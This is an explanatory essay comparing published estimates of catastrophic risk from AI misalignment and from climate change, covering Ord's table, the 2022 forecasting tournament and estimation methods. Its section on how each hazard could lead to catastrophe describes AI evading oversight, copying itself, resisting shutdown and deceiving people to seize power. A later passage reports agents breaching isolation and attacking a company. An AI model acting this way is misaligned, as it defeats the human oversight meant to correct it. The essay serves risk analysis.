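# Comparing catastrophic risk estimates for AI misalignment and climate change

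## What a catastrophic risk estimate states, and how AI misalignment and climate change differ

A catastrophic risk estimate is the probability someone assigns to an event severe enough to kill a large part of humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Scientists, forecasters and philosophers have estimated this probability for asteroids, pandemics and nuclear war. They have also estimated it for climate change and AI misalignment, two hazards that people create through ordinary economic activity. Climate change is warming caused mainly by burning fossil fuels. AI misalignment occurs when an AI system pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend.

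In the autumn of 2026, newspapers and essayists began to rank AI misalignment and climate change against each other. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, had left the AI company Anthropic in September, warning that the industry was gambling with people's lives. His colleague Evan Hubinger then put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade above 10%, according to *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* (Ball, 2026). In *A human environmentalism* (2026), the climate writer Bill McKibben still called the greenhouse effect by far the biggest threat the world has faced. The economist Paul Krugman treated both as existential threats in *The MAGA Plot(s) to Destroy Humanity* (2026), but added that the climate threat is not hypothetical.

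The Spectator's *AI, not climate change, is the greatest threat to mankind* (2026), a column published days before Coxon's resignation, ranked AI as the greater threat. It compared a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", an estimate from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, with the absence of any climatologist who gives one-in-four odds that nobody will be alive in 2040. But "really, really badly" includes outcomes well short of extinction and specifies no date. The comparison cannot show which risk is greater because its two sides concern different events, though AI might still rank first in a proper comparison.

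### The five parts of an estimate

A catastrophic risk estimate has five parts: the event, the severity threshold (how much harm the event must do to count), the period covered, the conditions assumed, and a rule for attributing the harm to one cause when several contributed. Two estimates can be compared directly only when all five parts match. People who give a figure in an interview tend to specify one or two of these parts.

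The vaguest part of a catastrophic risk estimate is often the event it refers to. AI researchers use the shorthand p(doom), but *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) reports that some of them mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society. Humanity could permanently lose control and still survive. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano on a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", but its headline mentions only extinction, which is a narrower event. The term existential catastrophe covers both, since it means human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential.

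Unless a source defines it differently, a global catastrophe means the death within five years of more than 10% of the people alive at the start of that period, which today is over 800 million people. *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues, 2023), a briefing for the United Nations disaster risk office, calls the 10% threshold arbitrary but widely adopted. It notes that some researchers prefer 25%, together with severe disruption of systems such as food supply. It estimates that COVID-19 killed around 0.1% of the world's population, so even the 10% threshold is about a hundred times higher. The choice of threshold can completely change a forecaster's answer. According to McKibben, Bill Gates thinks it would be hard for AI to kill everyone and guesses at a billion deaths, which would be a global catastrophe but not an extinction.

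Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, set a far lower threshold when they surveyed 272 AI experts. They defined a catastrophe as, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilization. COVID-19 killed several times that many people. Climate change may have met the financial threshold, since Prideaux (2026), in *THE CATASTROPHE WE PREFER TO IMAGINE*, points to climate-attributable losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Prideaux objects, fairly, that a threshold which sounds apocalyptic for AI is treated, for climate, as evidence of a problem still under debate. Prideaux also traces the talk of a 10% chance of extinction to a misreading of this survey, in which the experts gave many AI risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. That is only partly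 right, because Hubinger separately and explicitly gave a 10% chance of extinction.

An estimate needs to specify both the period in which the event may begin, such as ten years or "by 2100", and the period over which deaths are counted. Stauffer and colleagues report the criticism that common definitions omit the second period. Counting deaths over five years suits sudden disasters but excludes slow ones. If heat, hunger and disease killed a billion people evenly over a century, 50 million would die in any five years. That is about 0.6% of today's population, so the deaths would never count as a global catastrophe under the 10% rule.

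Conditions matter because many published numbers are conditional estimates, meaning that they assume something else happens. Climate projections usually assume a particular path of emissions. AI estimates may assume rapid progress, or some level of effort on safety. Saeri and colleagues asked their experts about business as usual and again about a world with pragmatic safeguards, and the number of risks with more than a 10% chance of catastrophe fell from 18 to five. To get from conditional estimates to an overall probability, one weights each by the chance of its scenario and adds the results:

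P(C) = Σ P(C | s) × P(s)

Here C is the catastrophe, and s runs over mutually exclusive scenarios that together cover every possibility. A scenario with a 5% chance of occurring can add at most five percentage points to the total probability of catastrophe, however severe the scenario is.

For both hazards, the most difficult question is which deaths to attribute to them. If drought in a warmer world pushed two nuclear-armed states into a war, one rule would attribute the deaths to the weapons that killed people. Another would attribute them to climate change if the war would not have happened without the warming. The second rule can count the same deaths under two hazards, so separate estimates may add up to more than the true total. Stauffer and colleagues identified ten hazards that could escalate to a global scale. They left climate change and AI off that list and classed them as processes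 that create or amplify other hazards. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI Didn't Invent Existential Risk* (2026) describes AI similarly, as something that changes the speed, scale and interaction of existing risks.

Misalignment also needs to be distinguished from other AI risks. A terrorist who designs a virus with the help of an obedient chatbot is misusing AI, but the chatbot's goals are not at fault. Saeri and colleagues' "dangerous capabilities" category includes misuse, misalignment and accidents, and they say it overlaps with their category for weapons and cyberattacks. A probability for "dangerous capabilities" is therefore not a probability of catastrophe from misalignment alone.

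### How each hazard could lead to catastrophe

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) in arguing that the danger from misalignment starts with an AI system's goals. Greater intelligence does not bring better goals. A complex goal such as human flourishing is harder to program than a simple one such as counting the digits of pi. Almost any goal also gives a very capable system a reason to acquire resources and avoid being switched off, since both help it achieve that goal.

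Loss of control could then come suddenly. A system more capable than people could evade oversight, copy itself to computers beyond its developers' reach, resist shutdown, and use weapons or attacks on infrastructure against anyone who might stop it. If AI had been helping to build its own successors, people might have had little time to understand the new system. Loss of control could also come gradually, without an attack. Companies and governments could hand over one decision after another because AI does the work more cheaply, until people no longer have the means to take the decisions back. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *AI Could Possibly End Humanity. How Are Humans Supposed to Process That?* (2026) describes a possible outcome in which AI hoards the world's economic resources and deprives people of food, housing or medicine. Scribner cites the 2026 International AI Safety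 Report's judgment that AI systems at the time could not cause humanity to lose control. To do so, AI would have to get much better at long-term planning, concealment and resisting shutdown.

Climate change would lead to catastrophe through a longer chain of events. Burning coal, oil and gas adds carbon dioxide to the air, where much of it stays for centuries, so warming depends on total emissions to date, not just this year's. Warming brings more extreme heat, heavier rain, deeper droughts and rising seas, which directly damage harvests, homes and health. The damage would probably also have to spread through society to become a global catastrophe, with several major harvests failing together, exporting countries holding back grain, people leaving places they can no longer live in, and governments collapsing or fighting. Stauffer and colleagues distinguish between the hazard, which is the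 harmful process itself, exposure, which is the presence of people and property in its way, and vulnerability, which is whatever makes them easy to hurt. Because vulnerability varies, a drought that costs a rich country money can cause famine in a poor one. Climate models describe the hazard but are much less informative about how societies respond.

### How risk builds up over time

The hazard rate is the chance per year that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. If the rate keeps a constant value r, the chance of getting safely through a short stretch of time dt is 1 − r dt. Multiplying those chances together over T years gives exp(−rT), so the probability of at least one catastrophe in T years is

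P = 1 − exp(−rT)

At a rate of 0.1% a year, the risk over a century is 9.5%, close to the 10% that multiplying the rate by 100 years would give. At 1% a year, multiplication gives 100%, far above the formula's 63%. When the rate varies from year to year, the sum of the yearly rates replaces rT in the formula.

Such a formula fits a state risk, which continues for as long as some condition lasts. A family in a house with faulty wiring runs a little risk of fire every night, and more nights mean more risk. A transition risk lies instead in passing through a change. The danger of a general anesthetic falls within the hours of the operation, and a patient who waits another month for surgery does not run that danger during the month. McAleese, who takes the distinction from Bostrom and uses the name "step risk" for the second kind, puts asteroid strikes and nuclear war among the state risks and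 the arrival of superintelligent AI among the transition risks. The probability of AI catastrophe in a given period is then the chance that the transition happens in that period, multiplied by the chance that it goes wrong:

P = P(transition within T years) × P(catastrophe | transition)

Two people can agree on how dangerous the transition to advanced AI is and still give very different estimates of the risk over the next ten years, because they expect the transition at different dates.

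The distinction also affects whether delay is safe. Waiting gives researchers more time to work on alignment, but it also prolongs exposure to every state risk that a well-behaved superintelligence might have removed. Bostrom judged those state risks low relative to the risk of the AI transition, according to *Superintelligence 27*, an online discussion of his book. McAleese's rule is that delay reduces total risk as long as a year of alignment work lowers AI risk by more than a year of waiting adds in other risks, which is sound, though both amounts are guesses.

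Neither hazard fits its label perfectly. McAleese expects total risk to level off after the AI transition, because by then either the catastrophe has occurred or an aligned system can prevent other catastrophes. That assumes a single decisive moment. If people lose control gradually, the risk accumulates for as long as they rely on systems they cannot check, which makes it much more like a state risk. Climate change is mostly a state risk, but its hazard rate rises with the temperature. It may also include transitions at tipping points, levels of warming beyond which part of the climate system changes by its own dynamics.

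### Chance, ignorance and belief

Catastrophe estimates combine uncertainty due to chance with uncertainty due to ignorance. A coin in the air and a coin that has landed under someone's hand both get a probability of one half, but the second coin's outcome is already fixed and the person guessing just doesn't know it. Whether several major harvests fail in the same summer depends largely on the randomness of weather. Climate sensitivity, which is how much the planet eventually warms when carbon dioxide doubles, is closer to the covered coin, because it has a value that researchers have only narrowed to a range. Uncertainty about whether a given training method produces an AI system with the intended goals also comes mostly from ignorance, though accidents of training and use play some part.

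The difference changes the arithmetic. Consider an invented hazard whose rate is either zero or 2% a year, with even odds on each. The risk over 50 years is zero if the rate is zero and 63% if it is 2%, so the overall risk is the average of the two, about 32%. Putting the average rate of 1% into the formula would wrongly give 39%. After 50 years without a catastrophe, the probability that the rate is 2% drops from 50% to about 27%. If the rate were known to be 1%, the next year would be as dangerous as the first, even after 50 years without a catastrophe.

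A frequency is a count of cases, such as the number of floods on a river over a given number of years. A degree of belief measures someone's confidence, and it can exist where there are no cases to count. Forecasters can check their degrees of belief across many events, because about one in ten of the events they gave a 10% chance should happen. They cannot check estimates of extinction this way. Saeri and colleagues say that their percentages summarize expert belief and are not calibrated frequencies. Scribner quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton as saying on CNN that such numbers, including Hinton's own 10–20%, are a "gut feeling".

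If the estimates are beliefs, it matters who holds them. Ball objects that journalists accepted Coxon's and Hubinger's warnings on the assumption that the people who build a technology must know best, and argues that the AI industry has set the terms of the debate. The objection has some merit, because expertise in building AI does not automatically carry over to forecasting what will happen to societies. That is a reason to ask for the argument behind an estimate, but it does not justify preferring a lower one.

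### The evidence behind the numbers

Climate scientists can draw on theory, measurements and past climates, and use each to correct the others. The physics of how carbon dioxide traps heat dates from the nineteenth century, and thermometer records for much of the globe go back to about 1850. Bubbles in Antarctic ice preserve air from the past 800,000 years. About 56 million years ago, a large release of carbon warmed the planet by roughly 5°C, and sediments show some of what followed. But none of this evidence covers a civilization of eight billion people living through several degrees of warming. The evidence is strong on temperature, good on many physical impacts, and thin on the later effects on societies, which would cause most of the deaths in a global catastrophe. Prideaux is right that climate change has an enormous record of actual harm, but records of floods and heatwaves are not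 enough on their own to estimate the probability of collapse.

There are no past cases of AI takeover. McAleese concedes that humanity has no experience of superintelligent systems and so relies on arguments from first principles, which can show that a danger is plausible but are a poor basis for choosing between 5% and 50%. AI researchers can, however, run the same model thousands of times and change one condition to see its effect, which climate scientists cannot do with the Earth. They can also learn from accidents. Drawing on reports by OpenAI and two independent investigators, The Spectator describes an accident in July 2026 in which some 1,200 of OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to be sealed off from one another, found a shared channel, exchanged 70,000 messages and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. According to the column, one of the investigators, Ajeya Cotra, judged this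 more than halfway to a full takeover. Her judgement is also a degree of belief, since no full takeover has been observed for comparison. Climatologists can still use temperature records from 1900, but AI test results go out of date quickly, because each describes one model and the forecast concerns successors that do not exist yet.

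## Toby Ord's table of existential risks

The best-known attempt to put AI misalignment and climate change on one scale is a table in *The Precipice* (2020), a book by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about 1 in 10 for "unaligned" AI and 1 in 1,000 for climate change. Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, published a long interview in which Ord explained most of the entries, and Aird (2020) recorded them in a database of published risk estimates. The main entries are:

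| Hazard | Ord's estimate for the next 100 years |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-made hazards | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made hazards, including nanotechnology | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
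| All hazards together | 1 in 6 |

### What the numbers refer to

Ord dates an existential catastrophe to the point of no return rather than to the resulting deaths. If warming became unstoppable in 2110 and ended civilization in 2400, it would count as a catastrophe in 2110. This handles slow disasters better than a five-year death count does, but Ord's severity threshold is extremely high. A collapse of civilization qualifies only if no civilization remains anywhere, as 15,000 years ago, and humanity is then more likely to die out than to recover. Ord thinks recovery would be likely because civilization arose independently more than five times.

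Under Ord's definition, a famine that killed half of humanity would not count as an existential catastrophe if the survivors rebuilt. An AI system that took permanent control of the future would count even if it killed nobody, and Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that he was not claiming AI would cause extinction. His 1 in 10 estimate for AI therefore includes outcomes in which people survive, while his 1 in 1,000 estimate for climate change excludes disasters from which humanity recovers, even if they kill a tenth of the population.

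Ord's estimates also account for the efforts he expects people to make. He put the total risk at about 1 in 3 if humanity mostly kept ignoring these hazards, then halved it because he expected near misses to frighten people into acting, above all on AI and engineered pandemics. His AI estimate would presumably be higher without that response.

Ord kept these subjective estimates apart from the scientific figures in the book, such as astronomers' odds of an asteroid impact. He thought it almost irresponsible to call a risk "serious" without saying whether he meant one in a million or one in ten. According to Aird, Ord warns readers not to take the numbers as completely objective and offers them only as a guide to the right order of magnitude. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, Aird still asks whether they imply too much precision. He also points out that Ord never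 exactly defines "unaligned AI", so it is unclear which kinds of AI failure the table's largest entry covers.

### The AI entry

Ord gets the AI entry by multiplying two probabilities, as in the formula for a transition risk:

P = P(AI surpasses human intelligence this century) × P(humanity loses its potential | it does) = 50% × 20% = 10%

The 50% matched what Ord took to be the typical view of AI experts, and the public's estimates in surveys were about the same. Ord based the 20% on the argument that humans, rather than other animals, control the future of life on Earth because they are intelligent and can communicate and work together. Building something more capable would remove this advantage, and researchers trying to align such systems with human values were finding it extremely difficult. Ord doubted that their chance of success was much above 80%.

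He also described how an AI system without a body could gain power. It could spread to millions of poorly secured computers, then pay, threaten or persuade people to act for it. Hitler and Stalin each came to command a large share of the world's military power mainly by influencing other people. Caution among developers might not prevent this, because those who judged the danger smallest would be the first to go ahead.

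The 20% has much weaker support than the 50%. There are no past cases to count, and Ord started by assuming that the chance of humanity losing control was between 5% and 95%. He rejected starting near zero and waiting for proof. Arden Koehler, one of the interviewers, objected that people who reason this way will worry most about whatever they understand least. Ord accepted that something has to limit the worry. For AI, he relied on the comparison with human intelligence and on the argument that goal-seeking systems have reasons to deceive people and take control. He added that someone who said 2% would not be far from his own view, since a little evidence could move such an uncertain number by a factor of five.

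### The climate entry

Ord had expected to show fairly easily that climate change posed hardly any existential risk, but found this difficult. He first considered a runaway greenhouse effect, in which the oceans evaporate and Earth becomes like Venus. A study in *Nature* had concluded that no amount of carbon dioxide could cause one. Scientists were less sure about a "moist greenhouse", which might add 40°C. Ord did not expect a moist greenhouse either, but he could not rule it out with much confidence.

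He then looked at frozen ground and methane clathrates, an ice-like material on the sea floor. Each holds more carbon than humans have emitted so far. Scientists expected any large release to take many centuries, though they could not put firm limits on it. Burning all known fossil fuels would release about as much carbon as the clathrates contain, and studies of that case suggested 9–13°C of warming. Ord found that large areas would remain habitable even in models with about 20°C of warming. He knew of no effect of climate change that could plausibly cause extinction or an irreversible collapse.

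Most of the 1 in 1,000 therefore represents risk from mechanisms that nobody has identified. Ord cited nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities could cause, as a precedent. Scientists did not describe it until 1982 and 1983, although nuclear weapons had existed since 1945. Past climates gave him only limited reassurance, because the continents were sometimes arranged differently and today's warming may be faster than any before it. These are good reasons not to put the risk at zero, but they do not explain why the entry is 1 in 1,000 rather than 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000.

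### Direct risks and risk factors

The climate entry covers only direct risk, meaning the chance that climate change itself destroys humanity's potential. Ord uses the term risk factor for something that makes other existential catastrophes more likely. To measure a risk factor, he imagines a century without it and asks how far the total risk would fall:

contribution of X = P(existential catastrophe) − P(existential catastrophe without X)

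Ord guessed that removing the threat of war between great powers would cut the total risk of 1 in 6 by about a tenth, which is 1 in 60, or 1.7 percentage points. Contributions measured this way can add up to more than the total risk, because a catastrophe that needs both a war and a dangerous AI system counts toward both.

Ord guessed that climate change contributes between 0.1% and 1% as a risk factor. Aird reads this as percentage points of total risk, because Ord said climate change poses somewhat more risk as a factor than directly. Ord mainly had in mind strain on governments and international relations, which would leave countries less able to handle other dangers. He was skeptical of scenarios in which two disasters coincide by chance, because two independent 1-in-100 events occur together only once in 10,000 cases. But he thought that even a middling amount of warming might raise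 the largest risks by a tenth. A tenth of his combined estimates for AI and engineered pandemics would be a little over one percentage point, just above the top of his range.

Ord's distinction lowers the climate entry because it assigns indirect harm to other entries in the table. A nuclear war set off by drought counts as nuclear war. If climate disputes ended an agreement on AI safety and a misaligned system then took over, the catastrophe would count under AI. Including these indirect routes could make the climate figure up to ten times higher, which would reduce the ratio of AI risk to climate risk from 100 to about 10. Ord acknowledged that researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk consider climate change a much bigger existential risk than he does, largely because of such indirect effects.

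### Ord's update in 2024

In *The Precipice Revisited*, a February 2024 talk, Ord judged that the existential risk from climate change had fallen. Many of the direst projections assumed a very high emissions path called RCP 8.5, but actual emissions were heading for somewhere between the two lowest of the four standard paths. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) had also narrowed its likely range for climate sensitivity from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. When Ord wrote *The Precipice*, there was about a 1 in 6 chance that the true value was above 4.5°C. The newer assessment put the chance that it exceeds 5°C at 5%.

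The harm from climate change depends on how much damage each degree does as well as on how much the planet warms. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *The Precipice Revisited* noted that between its 2014 and 2022 assessments the IPCC had lowered the temperatures at which it expected several severe impacts, some by about a degree. That could offset part of the benefit of less warming, although the commenter advised some skepticism about the IPCC's chart. Ord's conclusion about existential risk still seems right, because the unknown mechanisms behind his estimate are most plausible at extreme temperatures, which had become less likely.

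For AI, Ord saw large changes but no clear overall direction. The leading systems in 2019 were agents trained to defeat opponents in games, with no information about human values. Language models were not inherently agents, and their training data included vast amounts of human writing about right and wrong. The problem was now to make them act on it. Ord welcomed governments' new interest in AI, but feared that competition between the largest technology companies would push developers to take more risks. He also expected people to turn language models into powerful agents. People have since done so, as the accident involving some 1,200 of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 showed, so Ord's reassurance that language models were not inherently agents no longer holds.

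Ord thought the risk from nuclear war had risen because of the war in Ukraine and a likely new arms race. He gave no new numbers for any hazard. His earlier estimates were rounded, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and he thought none of the risks had changed by that much.

### Earlier lists and their methods

Ord's ranking resembles those in two earlier lists in Aird's database. In 2008, participants at an Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100. Their median answers were 19% overall, 5% for superintelligent AI, 5% for weapons made with molecular nanotechnology, 2% for an engineered pandemic and 1% for nuclear war. Aird lists no figure for climate change from that survey. In a 2015 report for the Global Challenges Foundation, Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong estimated the chance of extinction, or of a collapse without recovery,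 within a hundred years at 0.01% for climate change and 0–10% for AI.

Ord's AI entry is at the top of the 2015 range, and his climate entry is ten times the earlier figure. The agreement about AI is weaker confirmation than it looks because many of the people making such estimates had seen one another's numbers, as Aird warns. Experts can also become less worried about a risk over time. Nanotechnology weapons tied with AI in 2008, but by 2020 Ord had grouped nanotechnology with other hazards in a single 1-in-50 entry.

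SJ Beard, Thomas Rowe and James Fox reviewed the methods behind such estimates in a study reprinted in *An Anthology of Global Risk* (Beard and Hobson, 2024). They found no perfect method and recommended using several. More importantly, they concluded that researchers should apply whatever method they choose more openly and rigorously, so that others can examine its limits. Ord's AI entry is fairly open, because a reader can change either of its two factors and recalculate. For example, raising the first from 50% to 90% gives an estimate of 18%. The climate entry has no such factors to adjust, and both entries depend on one person's judgment.

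### Thorstad's criticisms

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks that Ord and others have exaggerated existential risks, and he began a series of essays on the subject with Ord's climate entry. He compared it with *Climate change and longtermism*, a book-length report by the researcher John Halstead. Halstead estimated that warming under current policy would most likely be around 2.7°C, with about a 5% chance of 4°C and well under a 1% chance of 6°C. The chance of 6°C had once seemed to be more than 10%.

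This evidence lowers the estimated climate risk without refuting Ord's reasoning, since he had already conceded that he knew of no mechanism. The bigger problem is that his argument gives little guidance about how large the risk is. His precedent is that scientists overlooked nuclear winter for decades, but Ord said in 2024 that there was still no known scientific pathway from an all-out nuclear war, with existing arsenals, to human extinction. The example shows that researchers can miss a terrible effect, but not that the effects they miss tend to be existential. Thorstad is probably right that 1 in 1,000 is too high for the direct risk, though nobody can show by how much.

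In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) disputes the claim that AI systems with almost any goal would seek power. He argues that the case for catastrophe needs a strong version of this claim, and that none of its leading defenses establishes one. Thorstad had earlier pointed out that more power would help almost any agent, including a toddler or a toad, achieve its goals. That does not mean the agent would try to disempower humanity.

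This criticism targets one of the main supports for Ord's 20%, since Ord said he would be much less worried without the arguments about deception and control and the comparison with human intelligence. But his estimate only requires the strong claim, or some other route to losing control, to be reasonably likely. The 20% would have to drop to 0.2% for the AI entry to fall to the level of the climate entry, and showing that the existing defenses of that claim fail is not enough to justify a cut that large.

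Much of this disagreement is about who has the burden of proof. In the interview *Evidence, uncertainty, and existential risk*, Thorstad discussed the maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Ord thinks such skepticism may help science guard against false positives but does not produce realistic probabilities. He is right that uncertainty does not justify an estimate near zero, but it does not justify 20% either. His figure depends heavily on how much weight one gives to the comparison between AI and humans.

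### The hundredfold ratio

The ratio between the two entries might be more trustworthy than the entries themselves. A commenter on the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* argued that some people are more optimistic in general, which distorts their absolute estimates more than their relative ones. If Ord is too gloomy about everything, dividing one of his numbers by the other removes the gloom. Suppose each estimate is the true risk multiplied by a shared error b and an error specific to that hazard:

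AI estimate = true AI risk × b × a

climate estimate = true climate risk × b × c

Dividing the first line by the second cancels b but leaves a/c. If the three errors are independent, the ratio is more reliable than either entry only when b tends to be larger than both a and c. That seems unlikely here. Ord reached the AI number by multiplying two probabilities and the climate number by allowing for unknown mechanisms, so many possible errors would affect only one of them. His reluctance to start near zero affects both numbers, but it matters more for AI, where there is less evidence to bring the number down.

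If Ord rounded both entries to the nearest factor of ten, the ratio between his unrounded guesses could be anywhere from 10 to 1,000. The ratio also depends on the definition of misalignment, as the same commenter noted, because a narrow definition moves some of the risk into other categories of AI risk.

Ord's ranking of AI above climate change is more robust than the ratio between his two estimates. AI would still rank above climate change if its estimate fell to 2% and the climate estimate rose to 1%, the top of Ord's range for climate change as a risk factor. However, in a direct reply to Ord, James Fodor put the existential risk from unaligned AI at 0.05%, half of Ord's figure for climate change. Fodor considered only one route to catastrophe and, according to Aird, asked readers not to take the estimate very seriously.

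## The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and its results so far

Ord's and Fodor's estimates are each one person's judgment. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which gathered estimates from 169 people under the same rules. About half were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts in tournaments. The rest were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics, climate change or catastrophic risk in general. The name includes "persuasion" because the institute paid participants for persuading one another as well as for accuracy.

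### Four stages of forecasting and debate

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 and covered 59 questions, many of them with several dates. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes four stages. Participants first forecast alone, then discussed the questions online in separate teams of superforecasters and experts. Next, the organizers merged each superforecaster team with an expert team, and the members debated again and submitted new forecasts. A final round of revision closed on 31 October. Each team also wrote up its members' main arguments, and the best write-ups won prizes.

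Few participants changed their minds, even the most active, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023). This may be partly because the debate was thin. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, wrote that efforts to persuade were spread over too many questions, since the organizers asked everyone to focus on at least 15 and encouraged them to look at more. He would have preferred to argue about a few central issues, such as how suddenly AI might go from human to superhuman ability. Another participant recalled waiting more than a week for replies from teammates who mostly used anonymous usernames.

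The experts were also an unusual sample. About 42% had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters dropped out. McCluskey, who dealt with only a small fraction of the participants, met nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. The median expert in the tournament is therefore not a good stand-in for the median AI researcher.

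### Paying for forecasts that nobody can check

An ordinary forecasting tournament pays the people whose forecasts came closest to the outcome. This cannot work for questions about 2100, which is decades away, or about extinction, after which no one would be alive to be paid. For dates after 2030, the organizers used reciprocal scoring, a method described in *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021). In its original form, an organizer recruits people with strong forecasting records and divides them into two groups that work independently. Each person then predicts the other group's median forecast. The prize is inversely proportional to the squared distance between the prediction and that median, so missing by two percentage points earns a quarter as much as missing by one. Because the prize depends only on the forecasts, the organizer can pay it as soon as they are in.

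Karger and colleagues use an example to explain why asking forecasters to guess each other's guesses can produce good estimates. Three forecasters must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if all three give the same number. They could answer zero with no effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modeling. Any of these answers wins if everyone gives it, so they might all settle on zero. But if one of them always does the serious modeling, and the other two know that someone in the group does, zero can no longer win and the others' best strategy is to do the modeling too.

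The argument assumes that people who work carefully and separately arrive at the same answer, but on AI risk they don't. Reciprocal scoring also gives forecasters a reason to ignore evidence that the other group may not have, although this matters less when the groups are large. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Large groups don't protect against a mistake that everyone shares, however, because if both groups overlook the same danger, the method rewards forecasters for overlooking it.

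Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on questions with checkable answers. They randomly assigned forecasters to reciprocal scoring, a standard accuracy score, or a control group with no reward for accuracy. Forecasters in the first two groups were about equally accurate, and both groups did better than the control group. This is decent evidence that reciprocal scoring gets people to make an effort, but it is not evidence that effort produces accurate forecasts about 2100.

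In the tournament, participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports that participants who predicted these groups' forecasts more accurately gave lower risk estimates. The median forecast of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38% among all superforecasters but 0.088% among the top-scoring fifth. Among AI experts, it was 3% overall and 0.24% in the top fifth, which contained only five people.

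Participants' scores for predicting each other's views are not a good reason to treat the lower risk estimates as corrections of the higher ones. Superforecasters and experts were about equally good at predicting experts' views, and superforecasters scored higher only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' views. Superforecasters are a small community whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another. People who were very worried about AI also tended to overestimate how worried everyone else was, which lowered their scores but does not necessarily mean they were wrong about AI.

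### The AI forecasts

The tournament defined a catastrophe by the usual 10% threshold, and extinction included any fall in the population to below 5,000. The median forecasts for AI were:

| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
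| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

These medians come from 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts. The questions did not mention misalignment, so forecasters could count deaths from the misuse of AI. They could not count a permanent loss of control that left most people alive. Ord's 10% includes that outcome, which partly explains why it is higher than the experts' 3%.

The severity threshold can change which of two hazards forecasters consider more likely. Superforecasters gave nuclear war a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100, almost twice their figure for AI, but a 0.074% chance of causing extinction, about a fifth of their figure for AI. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* (2023), Scott Alexander suggests this is because people in bunkers and on remote islands would probably survive a nuclear war, whereas an AI system could deliberately hunt down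 survivors.

Many of the teams' arguments for low estimates were about this last step. Skeptics argued that millions of people live in remote places and that an AI system would have little reason to devote the considerable resources needed to kill them. Other skeptics thought that progress would require new breakthroughs, or that people would refuse to put AI in charge of critical systems because the risk would be obvious. Forecasters with high estimates expected people to hand over such systems anyway for efficiency, and argued that a hostile AI system might need to succeed only once.

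The superforecasters expected advanced AI later than the experts did, but most of their disagreement about extinction risk seems to be about what happens once such systems exist. A survey after the tournament asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence, defined as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labor, arrives by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' figure was about nine times the superforecasters' before the assumption and still six times as high after it. The comparison isn't exact, because the follow-up question did not require AI to be the cause of extinction.

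Some of the disagreement between AI experts and superforecasters may not be about AI. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war. A commenter on the institute's announcement noted that nuclear experts put extinction from nuclear war at 0.55%, about seven times the superforecasters' figure, and that the AI experts' figure for AI was about eight times the superforecasters'. The ratio of AI risk to nuclear risk was therefore almost the same for experts and superforecasters, at a little over five to one. This is some support for the idea, raised earlier about Ord's table, that a ratio can be more reliable than the estimates behind it. The tournament's results cannot be used to check whether the ratio of AI risk to climate risk is equally stable.

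### What participants forecast about climate change

The climate questions were about how much the planet would warm, what hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost, how much carbon dioxide machines would remove directly from the air, and what share of electricity would come from solar and wind. The catastrophe and extinction questions covered AI, nuclear war, natural and engineered pathogens, non-human causes such as asteroids, and the total risk from all causes, but none was about human-caused climate change.

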